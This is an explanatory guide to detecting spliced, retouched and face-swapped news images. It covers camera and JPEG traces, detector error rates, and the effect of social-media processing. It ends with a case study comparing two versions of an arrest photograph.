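# Detecting spliced, retouched and face-swapped news images without the original file

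## What a camera records and what editing changes

Image forensics is the examination of a digital picture to find out where it came from and whether anyone changed it after capture. IEEE's *Image Forensics*, a short overview, divides the methods into active ones, which depend on a watermark or cryptographic signature that the camera inserts at capture, and passive ones, which use the picture alone. A news desk that receives a photograph through a messaging app or a social network usually has to use passive methods, because it has neither a signature nor the original file, meaning the file as the camera first saved it.

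Passive examination works because taking a photograph involves many physical and computational steps, most of which leave a measurable regularity, called a trace, in the pixels or the file. Editing can break the camera's traces and add new ones.

### From lens to file

A camera lens bends red, green and blue light by slightly different amounts, so the three colour images reach the sensor at slightly different sizes and thin colour fringes appear along edges. Böhme and Kirchner (2016) note in their textbook chapter *Media Forensics* that these fringes vary with position in the frame. An object moved from one side of a picture to the other therefore has fringes that do not match its new position.

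A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements. Some of the noise in its readings differs from shot to shot, because light arrives in random quantities and the electronics add small errors. The rest is fixed, because manufacturing leaves each element a little more or less sensitive than its neighbours. An element that reads one per cent high does so in every picture. This fixed pattern is the sensor fingerprint, or PRNU (photo-response non-uniformity), and an examiner can look for places in a picture where it is missing.

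The sensor's elements measure only brightness. To record colour, manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of tiny filters, most often the Bayer pattern, which repeats a square of two green filters, one red and one blue. Each pixel needs a red, a green and a blue value, but the sensor measures only one of them. The camera computes the other two from neighbouring readings, a step called colour filter array interpolation, or demosaicing. A 12-megapixel photograph therefore holds 36 million colour values, of which 24 million are computed. In the simplest form of demosaicing, the missing green value at a red element is the average of the four green readings around it, so readings of 100, 104, 98 and 102 give 101. Values that are predictable from their neighbours therefore alternate with measured ones in a regular pattern across the whole frame. If the pattern is absent or different in one area,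 Böhme and Kirchner consider it very likely that someone edited that area.

The camera then corrects colour and sharpens edges. Over 90% of photographs now come from phones, according to Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, and phones typically merge several exposures, sometimes from several lenses, into one picture. Some also run neural networks that fill in detail. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Samsung and the University of Toronto, gives the example of a licence plate beyond the reach of the phone's optics. AI zoom changed the letters R and M to A and N, and made an 8 look like a B. In another example, a QR code no longer scanned after the phone's night mode had brightened it. The researchers regard most such invention as harmless, such as crisper edges and texture, but an original file can still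 contain characters that were never in front of the lens.

Last comes saving, usually as a JPEG. The software converts the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, often stores the colour channels at lower resolution, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 frequency coefficients. One coefficient gives the block's average level, and each of the others gives the strength of a ripple of a certain fineness and direction. Most of the loss happens in the next step, when the software divides each coefficient F by a quantisation step Q and rounds:

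q = round(F / Q)

The file stores q, and a viewer program multiplies it by the step Q to get an approximate coefficient, F′ = q × Q. With a coefficient of 37 and a step of 10, the file stores 4 and the viewer gets 40. With the same step, the file stores a coefficient of 4 as 0, so its value is lost. The steps are larger for fine ripples, which people see poorly, and a lower quality setting makes all the steps larger.

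JPEG compression leaves two regularities in an image. At any given frequency, the coefficients cluster at multiples of the rounding step, so a step of 10 produces clusters at 10, 20, 30 and so on. Because the software compresses each block separately, faint seams also appear on a grid eight pixels wide. If someone crops three pixels off the left edge and saves the picture again, it carries two grids that do not line up. The second save also disturbs the clusters, an effect known as double compression.

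### Four kinds of edit

Splicing means pasting part of one picture into another. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* dismissed the photographer Brian Walski after he merged two frames from Iraq, shot moments apart, into one picture of a British soldier and a crowd of civilians. A pasted piece has gone through the chain separately, so it can differ from its surroundings at every stage: light, lens fringes, noise, mosaic pattern and compression. *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), guidance for forensic laboratories from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), gives an example in which one portion of an otherwise uncompressed picture shows 8 by 8 JPEG blocks, and its lighting, scale and depth of field do not match the rest. The differences are much smaller when both frames come from one camera, as in Walski's case.

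Noise and texture also vary within authentic photographs, for example between a smooth sky and a hedge. Böhme and Kirchner knew of no detector that reliably distinguished the inconsistencies caused by splicing from these ordinary differences.

Copy-move means pasting part of a picture elsewhere in the same picture, to hide or multiply something. A television advertisement for George W. Bush's 2004 re-election campaign showed a child waving a flag in front of a crowd of soldiers. Editors had covered Bush and his podium with soldiers copied from other parts of the photograph. Because the pasted piece comes from the same exposure, its noise level, colour and compression history match its surroundings. But it still carries the fixed sensor pattern of its original position, and it matches the area it was copied from more closely than separate parts of a scene normally match. If the editor also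 rotates or enlarges the copy, the software has to interpolate new pixels, which leaves a periodic pattern.

Retouching alters pixels in place, for example by smoothing, healing, recolouring or sharpening. In September 2026 a picture circulated in which a microphone seemed to cast a moustache-like shadow on the upper lip of Alice Weidel, leader of the German party AfD. The fact-checking site Lead Stories traced it to a 2016 photograph that has the microphone but no shadow (*Fact Check*, 2026). Different tools damage traces from different stages of the camera's processing. Smoothing removes sensor noise and the repeating pattern left by the colour mosaic, while darkening can leave much of both in place and mainly changes the distribution of brightness values.

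A face swap replaces one person's face with another's and keeps the rest of the picture or video. A clip that spread in November 2026 appeared to show the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with her bare feet on a desk. Another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) found an earlier version with a different woman in it. In a swap like this, a neural network generates the face, so those pixels never passed through a lens, a sensor or a filter mosaic. The software fits the face into frame after frame, and saving compresses the whole video again. Tests designed for still pictures are harder to use on video because video compression predicts one frame by shifting patches of another, and Böhme and Kirchner note that the shifted noise can look like copy-move.

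### What a blind test can answer

A blind test uses only the suspect file. Böhme and Kirchner set it out as a statistical hypothesis test. Let X be the suspect picture and pₐ the distribution of authentic pictures, that is, a full account of which arrays of pixels cameras produce and how often. The examiner chooses between two hypotheses:

- H₀: X comes from pₐ.
- H₁: X does not come from pₐ.

The problem is that nobody knows pₐ, which Böhme and Kirchner call "arguably unknowable". It ranges over millions of values at once, and it depends on the circumstances and on what the examiner already knows.

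Examiners test assumptions about one stage of capture or processing at a time. Each test reduces the picture to one or two numbers tied to that stage, such as the strength of the repeating pattern left by the camera's color mosaic. A laboratory cannot chart the distribution of a picture's 36 million values, but it can measure how one such number varies across large sets of authentic and altered pictures. In an authentic picture, the examiner expects traces of a plausible camera, consistent across the entire frame, and no traces of manipulation.

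If the number falls far outside the authentic range, the assumption about that stage fails, and the examiner has evidence that something processed the picture there. If it falls inside the range, that stage looks ordinary, but the picture may still have been altered at another stage or in a way that doesn't change this number. More tests can catch more kinds of alteration, but no set of tests can rule out all of them, because a few numbers can't fully describe pₐ.

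A forger doesn't need great skill to hide an edit from forensic tests. They can print the altered picture and photograph the print, which adds genuine lens, sensor, mosaic and JPEG traces across the whole image. Böhme and Kirchner include this step in their model of how images are produced and note that many published methods assume it doesn't happen. Shrinking the forgery and compressing it heavily is even easier. Most tests are statistical and become less precise as data is lost, and a small, blurry file looks normal on the web.

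SWGDE takes the same position for laboratories. It says it is "impossible to prove a negative result", but it allows an examiner to conclude after thorough work that manipulation is unlikely. It also warns that a trained examiner may miss some edits to a single still, so it recommends working from a series of pictures or from video. The weight an opinion of "unlikely" deserves depends on how reliably the tests have caught that kind of edit in files of that quality.

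### Processing and deception

A failed assumption suggests that an image has been processed, but nearly every published photograph has had some processing. *What counts as manipulation*, World Press Photo's 2026 rules for its photojournalism contest, states that "processing by itself is not manipulation". The rules let photographers crop out extraneous details, remove sensor dust and adjust colour within limits, but forbid adding, rearranging or removing people and objects.

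Toning shows why a test cannot draw that line. If a picture with only ten brightness levels, 0 to 9, is brightened with the curve output = 9 × (input / 9)^0.6, rounded to whole levels, the inputs 0 to 9 become 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Levels 1 and 3 are now empty, while 6 and 8 each hold two inputs. A real picture, with 256 levels, shows the same gaps and peaks whether a picture editor lifted the shadows for print or a propagandist changed the tone of a face. Böhme and Kirchner conclude that even a perfect technical detector could not settle whether an edit is legitimate, since the same operation can be proper in one context and deceptive in another.

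Even people who have rules to apply often have to judge how much editing is too much. In the 2016 World Press Photo contest, the organisers disqualified seven of 174 finalists for cloning and 22 for extreme processing, according to TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest*.

Phones make it harder to separate recording from editing. World Press Photo bars AI enlargers such as Adobe Super Resolution because they introduce new information, yet the AI zoom that Masud and colleagues describe does much the same thing before the phone saves the file. In *LAION-Mobile*, Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) propose to call a picture real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever the phone did to it, and fake only if a generative model synthesised the content. This definition makes an ordinary night-mode photograph real, but it doesn't settle the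 case of the licence plate, which was both captured and synthesised. Harmless effects can also cause errors in forensic tests. Iuliani and colleagues found that Apple's portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially, caused false matches between pictures and cameras. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) starts from that finding.

Comparison with a reference version, meaning any earlier or less altered copy of the same picture, avoids much of this difficulty. The examiner lines up the two copies and looks for differences, without needing a theory of what authentic pictures look like. A blind test on the Weidel picture could at best have marked an odd patch above the lip. The 2016 photograph shows what was there before, and so whether the change matters. World Press Photo relies on the same advantage. Its *Why manipulation matters* explains that since 2014 it has required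 original camera files for entries still in the running in the second-to-last round. The comparison is only as reliable as the reference, though, and someone has to establish which copy came first, as Lead Stories did for the Ocasio-Cortez clip.

### How to read a test's error rates

Suppose a laboratory tries a test on 15 pictures whose history it knows, 5 altered and 10 authentic. The test gives each a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious pictures. The altered ones score 95, 90, 70, 60 and 30. The authentic ones score 80, 50, 45, 40, 35, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5. The test flags every picture whose score reaches a set threshold.

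| Threshold | Altered pictures flagged (recall) | Authentic pictures flagged (false-positive rate) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 100% | 0.57 |
| 55 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 80% | 0.80 |
| 45 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 57% | 0.67 |

Recall is the share of altered pictures that the test finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of authentic pictures that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are altered, which is 4 out of 7 at the lowest threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low.

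Researchers also use F1 to score localisers, which are models trained to mark altered pixels, by counting pixels instead of pictures. If a pasted figure covers 10,000 pixels and the model marks 8,000, of which 6,000 lie on the figure, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.67.

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one altered and one authentic picture in which the altered picture scores higher. Here that is 43 of 50 pairs, so the AUC is 0.86. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. From a high AUC, a desk can conclude that some good threshold exists for the pictures in that trial, but not where the threshold lies or whether it holds for other pictures.

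Von Stryk and Keuper ran twelve detectors of generated pictures on real phone photographs. Each detector gives one score for the whole image. One of them, UnivFD, had an AUC of 1.00 in its developers' tests but 0.60 on a 2026 mix of real and generated pictures. Von Stryk and Keuper set its threshold twice, each time at the point where false positives and misses are equally frequent. With the threshold from older generated pictures, UnivFD flagged 0.2% of 9,115 real phone photographs but caught essentially none of the modern fakes. With the threshold from the 2026 mix, it flagged 39.1% of the same photographs. A false-positive rate means little without the recall at the same threshold and a description of the pictures used to measure both. How useful a flag is to a particular news desk also depends on what share of the pictures the desk checks are altered.

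### From hand-built tests to trained models

Researchers developed the early tests one at a time, each drawing on knowledge of a particular stage in how a picture is made or edited. Fridrich, Soukal and Lukáš published a copy-move detector in 2003. In 2005 Popescu and Farid published tests for traces of resizing and rotation and for breaks in the repeating pattern left by the camera's color mosaic. In 2006 Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan showed how to identify a camera by its sensor noise. By the end of the decade there were tests based on pixel statistics, file formats, camera traces, the physics of light, and the geometry of the scene. When such a test fails, an examiner can usually explain why, for instance because heavy compression has erased the mosaic pattern or the picture is too dark for its noise to be readable.

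Trained models learn to tell authentic pictures from altered ones using large collections of both. In *Overview of Digital Image Forgery Detection*, Čisar (2025) traces the shift from signal-based tests to neural networks such as ManTra-Net (2019), and then to transformers, the network design behind today's language models. He finds that the networks often do better than the older methods on sophisticated forgeries, but they need large amounts of training data and their results are hard to explain.

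In Böhme and Kirchner's test, a trained model replaces the unknown pₐ with whatever authentic pictures its developers collected. Keuper and Keuper found that detectors of generated images mostly used the same few datasets, many of them ten to fifteen years old and low in resolution. They photographed identical scenes with an iPhone 13 mini in good and poor light, and one frequency-based detector's accuracy on these genuine pictures fell from 100% in good light to 50% in poor light. The experiment used only a few dozen pictures. A much larger trial by von Stryk and Keuper did not confirm the suspicion that heavier phone processing raises false alarms. Two detectors flagged more of the heavily processed photographs, four flagged fewer, and six showed no clear difference. That trial could not settle the question for current phones, because only 0.03% of the pictures in its source collection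 with a known phone release date came from models released in 2021 or later.

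## Establish the question and which copy you have

An examination starts with the claim about the picture, because different claims need different evidence. Someone may claim that an editor changed the pixels, as with the shadow on Alice Weidel's lip, or that software replaced a face, as in the clip of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The picture may also be unaltered but have a caption that gives the wrong place, date or event. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked misinformation, found that pictures presented in a false context are often authentic. Such a picture should pass every pixel test, but those tests can't show whether the caption is true.

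In *Fact or Fake*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) measured how an automated fact-checking system performs when it treats a detector's verdict as evidence about a claim. They used two public collections of pictures paired with text, MMFakeBench and DGM4. Five detectors given only the picture reached F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.53 on MMFakeBench and 0.33 to 0.49 on DGM4. A language-model system that searches outside sources and generates arguments for and against the claim before giving a verdict scored 0.81 and 0.55. When the researchers added a detector's verdict to that system's evidence, its scores fell to 0.74 and 0.51.

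The detectors scored low partly because most false items in MMFakeBench rely on misleading text or a reused picture, so "real" can be correct for the pixels even when the claim is false. But DGM4 does contain swapped and edited faces, and the detectors often rated those real too, because the altered areas were small or subtle. In one case, the detector rated a face swap made with InfoSwap as real with high confidence, the system cut its visual analysis short, and accurate background text then led it to the verdict "real". The experiment covers one automated system, and a person who knows a detector's error rates may weigh its output better.

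A detector can also fail because it was built for another kind of fake. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes February 2024 trials of free and low-cost detectors. In an example reproduced by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), a detector for AI-generated images rated a screenshot from a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin as likely real. A face swap keeps the rest of the frame, so most of that screenshot could have been genuine footage.

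The opposite error occurred in Georgia, where a detector flagged a video from a legal case against protesters as AI. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, report that experts traced the alarm to blurred sections and a red circle that an editor had added to point something out. They also note that many detectors analyse only faces, which makes them useless for footage of explosions or fires. "Is this fake?" is therefore too vague to test, while a specific question such as "Did anyone change the area above the lip?" helps determine which tests apply and what a result would mean.

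### Finding the best copy

The best copy is the original file. The examiner should ask the sender who took the picture, on what device, and how the sender got it. The sender should then transfer the file itself instead of pasting the picture into a chat. WeChat, for example, has separate "File" and "Original" modes, which *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) avoided to test the app's default processing.

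If the picture is already circulating and nobody can supply the file, the usual advice is to find the earliest upload. Karageorgiou, Bammey and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images*, worked with staff at the news agency AFP to collect copies of four AI-generated pictures that fact-checkers had exposed. Most detectors did worse the longer a picture had been online. Using early copies instead of late ones raised balanced accuracy by an average of 6.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and its accuracy on fake ones, so guessing gives 50%.

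Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, compared several rules for choosing a copy. They ran six detectors on simulated chains of reposts and on 9,646 copies of 162 viral pictures, some real and some AI-generated. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the six detectors.

| Copy or copies used | Simulated reposts | Viral pictures |
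|---|---|---|
| One copy at random | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Largest copy | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Copy with the highest JPEG quality setting | 69.1% | 63.7% |
| Earliest copy by date | not tested | 67.3% |
| Copy that a visual-quality model rates best | 77.3% | 66.1% |
| All copies, plain average of scores | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| All copies, weighted by visual quality | 81.6% | 70.3% |

The largest copy can be a poor choice because someone may have shrunk the picture and enlarged it again. A high JPEG quality setting reflects only the last save. Dates can mislead too, since the first upload may have disappeared. For the viral pictures, the earliest copy was still the best single choice, but it beat a random copy by only four points.

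The weighted method shows why an examiner should keep every copy. At each level of quality, it fits one bell curve to the scores of known real pictures and another to those of known fakes. It then calculates how many times more probable the observed score is under the "fake" curve than under the "real" one, and the logarithm of that ratio is the copy's weight. Suppose that for sharp copies the curves centre on −2 and +2, each with a spread of 1. A score of 1 then has a weight of (3² − 1²) / 2 = 4. If the curves for blurry copies have the same spread but centre on −0.2 and +0.2, the same score has a weight of (1.2² − 0.8²) / 2 = 0.4. The method adds the weights, so a blurry copy changes the total only slightly. Adding them assumes that the copies are independent evidence, which Guillaro and colleagues admit is untrue in practice. They also tested only detectors of AI-generated pictures, not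 localisers.

Many copies are the same file. Karageogiou and colleagues found only 955 different files behind 2,833 web addresses. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's bytes, identifies such duplicates. An examiner who records the checksum on receiving a file can later show that the file has not changed.

A download is better than a screenshot, which saves only what the display shows. The phone or computer decodes the picture, scales it to fit the screen and saves those pixels in a new file with a new date, without the earlier file's metadata or compression settings.

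### What the file structure reveals

A JPEG file contains data about the picture as well as the picture. These are the parts worth checking:

- **Metadata.** Cameras write a block of fields known as EXIF, which can include the camera model, exposure, lens and date. Editing programs may add their own name in a "Software" field or change the modification date.
- **Quantisation tables.** The file has to store the 64 rounding steps used for each block, so that a viewer can reverse the division.
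- **Thumbnail.** Many cameras embed a miniature of the picture. If an editing program leaves the old miniature in place, it may still show the scene before the edit.
- **Pixel dimensions.** A size that the camera cannot produce points to cropping or resizing.

Quantisation tables are informative because manufacturers choose their own. Farid (2006), in *Digital Image Ballistics from JPEG Quantization*, proposed comparing a file's table with a database of known cameras. Kee, Johnson and Farid, in *Digital Image Authentication from JPEG Headers*, added the thumbnail, the layout of the EXIF block and the Huffman codes, the tables JPEG uses to pack its numbers. Of 1.3 million pictures from 773 cameras and phones, 62% had a combination of settings unique to one camera model, and 80% had a combination shared by three or fewer models. If a file's metadata lists one model but its other settings fit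 another, the file is probably not the original. Such databases need continual additions. According to an interview in Forensic Focus, *Forensic Source Identification Using JPEG Image Headers*, the early studies dealt mainly with traditional cameras, not phones.

Tables can also identify software. According to Wagner (2017), who writes about JPEG analysis on his own website, most programs and internet services use the standard tables, while Photoshop uses its own. The usual formula for quality settings of 50 or more is:

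step = (base × (200 − 2 × quality) + 50) / 100, rounded down

The standard brightness table starts with base values of 16, 11, 10, 16 and 24. At quality 75 these become 8, 6, 5, 8 and 12. A file with that sequence went through a program that uses the standard tables at quality 75, but the program could be a social network, a phone app or an image editor.

Metadata is easy to change. *Detecting Forged (Altered) Images* (Kuznetsov, Severyukhin and colleagues, 2013), a paper from a company that sells a forgery detector, treats a discrepancy in the fields as a sign of alteration but gives no weight to fields that look normal. Even a discrepancy can have an innocent cause, such as rotating a picture before sending it. Faking the file's whole structure is harder, because the forger has to match the tables, thumbnail and order of the fields to one camera. Böhme and Kirchner say this takes knowledge,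 skill and patience.

Iuliani's doctoral thesis at the University of Florence, *Image Forensics in the Wild*, ranks findings on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0 the examiner has no evidence of change. At level 1 the examiner knows that the file has changed since the camera saved it, at level 2 where it was changed, at level 3 what kind of edit was made, and at level 4 which tool or technique was used. A metadata mismatch reaches level 1. After an upload, the examiner cannot tell from a mismatch whether someone edited the picture first, because platforms routinely strip or rewrite most of the file structure.

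### What platforms do to traces

*ODDN* (2024), a study of detection on social networks, lists four stages in Facebook's handling of an upload: format conversion, resizing, enhancement and JPEG compression. Other large platforms process uploads similarly, and each stage damages different traces.

1. **Format conversion.** The platform decodes the upload into plain pixels and builds a new file. The old tables and thumbnail disappear, usually along with most of the metadata.
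2. **Resizing.** Facebook shrinks pictures larger than 2,048 pixels. A phone photograph 4,032 pixels wide loses about half its width, so each new pixel blends roughly four old ones. Averaging four independent values halves their random variation, which weakens sensor noise. The mosaic pattern repeats every two pixels and largely vanishes, while the old 8-pixel compression grid shrinks to about 4 pixels. A pasted object keeps only a quarter of its pixels.
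3. **Enhancement.** Facebook filters some blocks of a picture and not others, by rules that outsiders have not fully worked out. Noise can then vary across an authentic picture, and uneven noise is also what a splice produces.
4. **JPEG compression.** At quality 75, the step for the finest purely horizontal ripples is 31. The software rounds any such ripple with a strength below about 15 to zero. Sensor noise is much weaker than that, so it survives only where strong detail in the scene carries it over the threshold.

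The final save also adds seams between blocks, which detectors can easily mistake for forgery, according to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025). Kuznetsov and colleagues dropped the colour-mosaic test from their commercial tool because they found no statistically meaningful differences, especially after repeated JPEG saves.

*Déjà VAE* (2026) tested how one extra round of processing affects the detection of AI-generated pictures. It resized each picture once and saved it again at quality 75. Separately, it removed differences in size and shape between the real and generated pictures in the test set, which detectors could use as a shortcut. For every detector, the extra resize and save caused most of the loss in performance.

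### Scores after one upload

*From Passive Perception to Active Memory* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tests six localisers on manipulated pictures before and after processing by four platforms. It reports pixel-level F1 scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Localiser | Before upload | Facebook | Weibo | WeChat | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesorch | 0.703 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.583 | 0.677 |
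| SparseViT | 0.557 | 0.493 | 0.529 | 0.365 | 0.506 |
| BoxPromptIML | 0.552 | 0.532 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.530 |
| PIM | 0.548 | 0.581 | 0.566 | 0.505 | 0.585 |
| MFI-Net | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.455 | 0.363 | 0.474 |
| WSCL | 0.349 | 0.124 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.123 |

Every model's score fell most on WeChat. Mesorch scored highest on all four platforms, and PIM's score fell only on WeChat. PIM's small gains elsewhere do not mean that compression helps, because a slight shift in a model's output can raise or lower F1 when the threshold stays fixed.

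The platform test appears to have used CASIA v1, an old public set of spliced and copy-moved pictures, because every model except WSCL has the same score before upload as it does on that set. Those pictures measure only 384 by 256 pixels, so Facebook had no reason to shrink them, and the test leaves out much of the damage that resizing does to a modern photograph. The models had also trained on a related collection, which inflates their scores.

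A localiser that depends on compression traces can lose far more. *Image Forgery Localization with State Space Models* (2024) reports that one such localiser, CAT-Net, scored 0.633 on CASIA v1 pictures from Facebook, about 0.42 on those from Weibo and WhatsApp, and 0.139 on those from WeChat. *CBDiff* (2025) reports that TruFor, which relies more on noise, scored 0.672 on Facebook and 0.569 on WeChat. The choice of pictures matters as much as the platform, since CAT-Net still scored 0.848 after WeChat on another set, Columbia. *DF-Net* (2025) reports almost no loss on platform copies and credits a training method designed to handle shrinking and filtering.

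These results also go out of date because platforms change their processing. *TruFor* (2022) used copies of standard test sets that other researchers had already uploaded to the platforms. For video, *Bridging the Gap* (2025) repeated its uploads because the existing test clips had gone through the 2021 versions of Facebook and YouTube. It found that a platform tends to change resolution consistently but can vary the strength of compression.

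### Reposts, screenshots and photographs of screens

A viral picture has usually been uploaded more than once. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated pictures through messaging and social platforms two to six times each. They also printed or displayed the pictures, then scanned or photographed them. Of 17 detectors, 14 caught fewer fakes after the reposts and 16 caught fewer after scanning or photographing.

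The losses varied widely between detectors. SAFE caught 98.3% of the fakes at first and 0.9% after the reposts, while DRCT fell only from 93.5% to 92.8%. DIRE stayed at about 90% after the reposts but fell to 1.4% on scanned and photographed copies. SAFE also correctly passed more real pictures after the reposts, 98.9% instead of 88.2%, because it now called nearly everything real. A "real" verdict from such a detector on a worn copy is almost no evidence that the picture is real. Other detectors produced more false alarms. GramNet, for example, wrongly flagged 25% of the real pictures in their first state and 38% after scanning or photographing.

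*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) used the same pictures and found that a simple classifier on top of MetaCLIP2, a general-purpose vision model, was about 72% accurate in both conditions. Its researchers suggest that such models pick up structure and meaning, which survive better than fine pixel patterns. All these trials tested detection of fully AI-generated pictures, so they show how fragile faint traces are but don't give error rates for a small splice.

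WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that runs a rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes, finds that detection tools can be highly effective on well-structured, high-quality material. Wojciak and anlen, who work there, describe a video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky whose resolution was too low for the detectors to give a conclusive result. Another clip, of a strike on Tehran, was a recording of security footage playing on a monitor.

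According to Iuliani's thesis, checks based on perspective, shadows and lighting, which depend on the visible scene, tolerate this treatment better. The table below uses these mechanisms and results to match tests to copies. Searching for an earlier version is worthwhile in every case.

| Copy in hand | Tests still worth running | Tests to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Camera file, sent as a file | All of them, starting with metadata, tables and thumbnail | None |
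| Full-size export from an editing program | Thumbnail, compression history, sensor noise, copied areas, localiser | Matching the file structure to a camera |
| Download after one upload | Pixel dimensions, copied areas, scene checks, a localiser with published scores for that platform | Colour mosaic, camera match from the file structure; sensor noise if the platform shrank the picture |
| Small copy after many reposts | Scene checks, large copied areas | Compression history, sensor noise, colour mosaic; a localiser's negative result carries no weight |
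| Screenshot | Scene checks, large copied areas, after cropping away the interface | All file-structure checks, compression history, sensor noise |
| Photograph or scan of a screen or print | Scene checks | All file-structure and camera-trace tests, which would describe the second device |
| Video downloaded from a platform | Face-swap tests if the face is large and clear enough, scene checks | Still-picture tests on single frames |

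## Look for an earlier version or a mark from the editing tool

Whatever the copy's condition, it is worth searching for an earlier version to compare it with, and for a mark that an AI tool or camera deliberately added, before running any statistical test. Both searches take minutes and can answer questions that pixel tests leave open.

Suppose 10 of every 100 pictures that reach a desk are altered, and a test catches 80% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 10% of authentic ones. The test raises 8 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so an alarm is more likely to be wrong than right. Finding an earlier version without the alteration removes that uncertainty, because an editor can see the change and publish the two versions side by side.

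### Searching for an earlier version

A reverse image search uses a picture as the query. The search engine reduces the picture to a short numerical description and looks in its index for pictures with similar descriptions, so it can find copies with a different size, crop or colour.

1. **Search in several engines.** Each engine indexes a different part of the web. Putterman (2024), in *Princess Kate's altered photo*, suggests Google Images and TinEye.
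2. **Search parts of the picture.** Crop away captions and borders first. Then crop out the suspicious area and search the rest. Without the face, for example, an engine may match the room and clothes of a face-swapped picture to the source footage.
3. **Sort by date.** TinEye can list its oldest matches first, but its dates record when its crawler found a picture, which may be long after publication. Open each early match and read the date on the page itself.
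4. **For video, search key frames.** These are the frames that a video file stores in full, while it stores the others as changes. InVID WeVerify, a free browser plugin for journalists, extracts them so that each can go through an image search.
5. **Save every version.** Keep the file, the address and the time, and archive the page, because the person who posted it may delete it.

When PolitiFact checked a false video about Donald Trump and the Walter Reed military hospital, the copies it found dated from 19 to 21 April 2026. Such a narrow range suggests that the clip is new and leaves the checker with few accounts to question.

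A search that finds no match is weaker evidence than one that does, because the source picture may be on a private phone, in a messaging group or on a page that no search engine has indexed. It can still count against a specific claim. In July 2026 social media users said that a newly released photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell in a rehabilitation facility came from his hospital stay in 2023, or that AI had made it. McCullough (2026) reports in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* that PolitiFact found no earlier copy online, and that the forensic experts it consulted found no evidence of AI generation. Copies of a press photograph from 2023 would probably be online, so the failed search made that claim unlikely, but it had no bearing on whether AI had made the picture.

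### Aligning and overlaying the two versions

To compare two copies, the examiner scales one to the size of the other and shifts it until fixed features, such as a door frame or a badge, line up. Software can do this by finding matching points in both copies and calculating the shift, scale and rotation between them. The examiner then switches between the aligned copies or subtracts one from the other, pixel by pixel.

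Extra JPEG saves produce small differences across the frame, mostly around edges and texture. A wall might have a brightness of 120 in one copy and 122 in the other. An edit usually produces a larger difference with a clear boundary, such as a cheek that measures 130 in one copy and 95 in the other. If every outline in the scene stands out in the comparison, the copies are probably misaligned by a pixel or so. An AI editor that rewrites every pixel also causes small differences everywhere, so the examiner should look for changes in content and not only in texture.

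An overlay shows where two versions differ but not which of them is closer to the scene. Several clues help with the order:

- **Date of posting.** This is when someone uploaded the copy, not when someone made it. An editor can post an altered picture before the photographer posts the source.
- **Crop and detail.** A copy that shows more of the scene at the edges, or finer real detail, is unlikely to come from the smaller one. AI tools that extend or sharpen pictures weaken this clue.
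- **Inherited changes.** If both copies have the same blur or crop, one comes from the other or both come from the same edited file.

Inherited changes are also a reminder that the earliest version online may itself be edited.

### The arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 22 January 2026 the US government announced the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. At 10:21 a.m. homeland security secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong in custody, showing no emotion, with an officer beside her. At 10:54 the White House account posted the same scene, but with her mouth open, her brow furrowed and tears on her cheeks. The White House had added a text banner and did not disclose any change to the face.

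X builds each post's ID number from the time of posting. Subtracting one post's number from the other's and dividing by 2²² gives the gap in milliseconds, here 1,945,569, or 32 minutes and 26 seconds. The result does not depend on the time zone in a screenshot. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reports that several image search tools found the earliest copy of the calm version on Noem's account and the earliest copy of the crying version on the White House account.

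Thompson's Lead Stories article *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest* uses InVID WeVerify to make an animation that switches between the White House picture and the one Noem's account posted. The officer's body, the background and a pixelated blur over the officer's face stay the same. Someone had therefore blurred the face before Noem's account posted the photograph, and the White House picture comes either from her copy or from another copy of the same blurred file. Hany Farid, a forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also overlaid the two pictures and concluded that the White House version was manipulated, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

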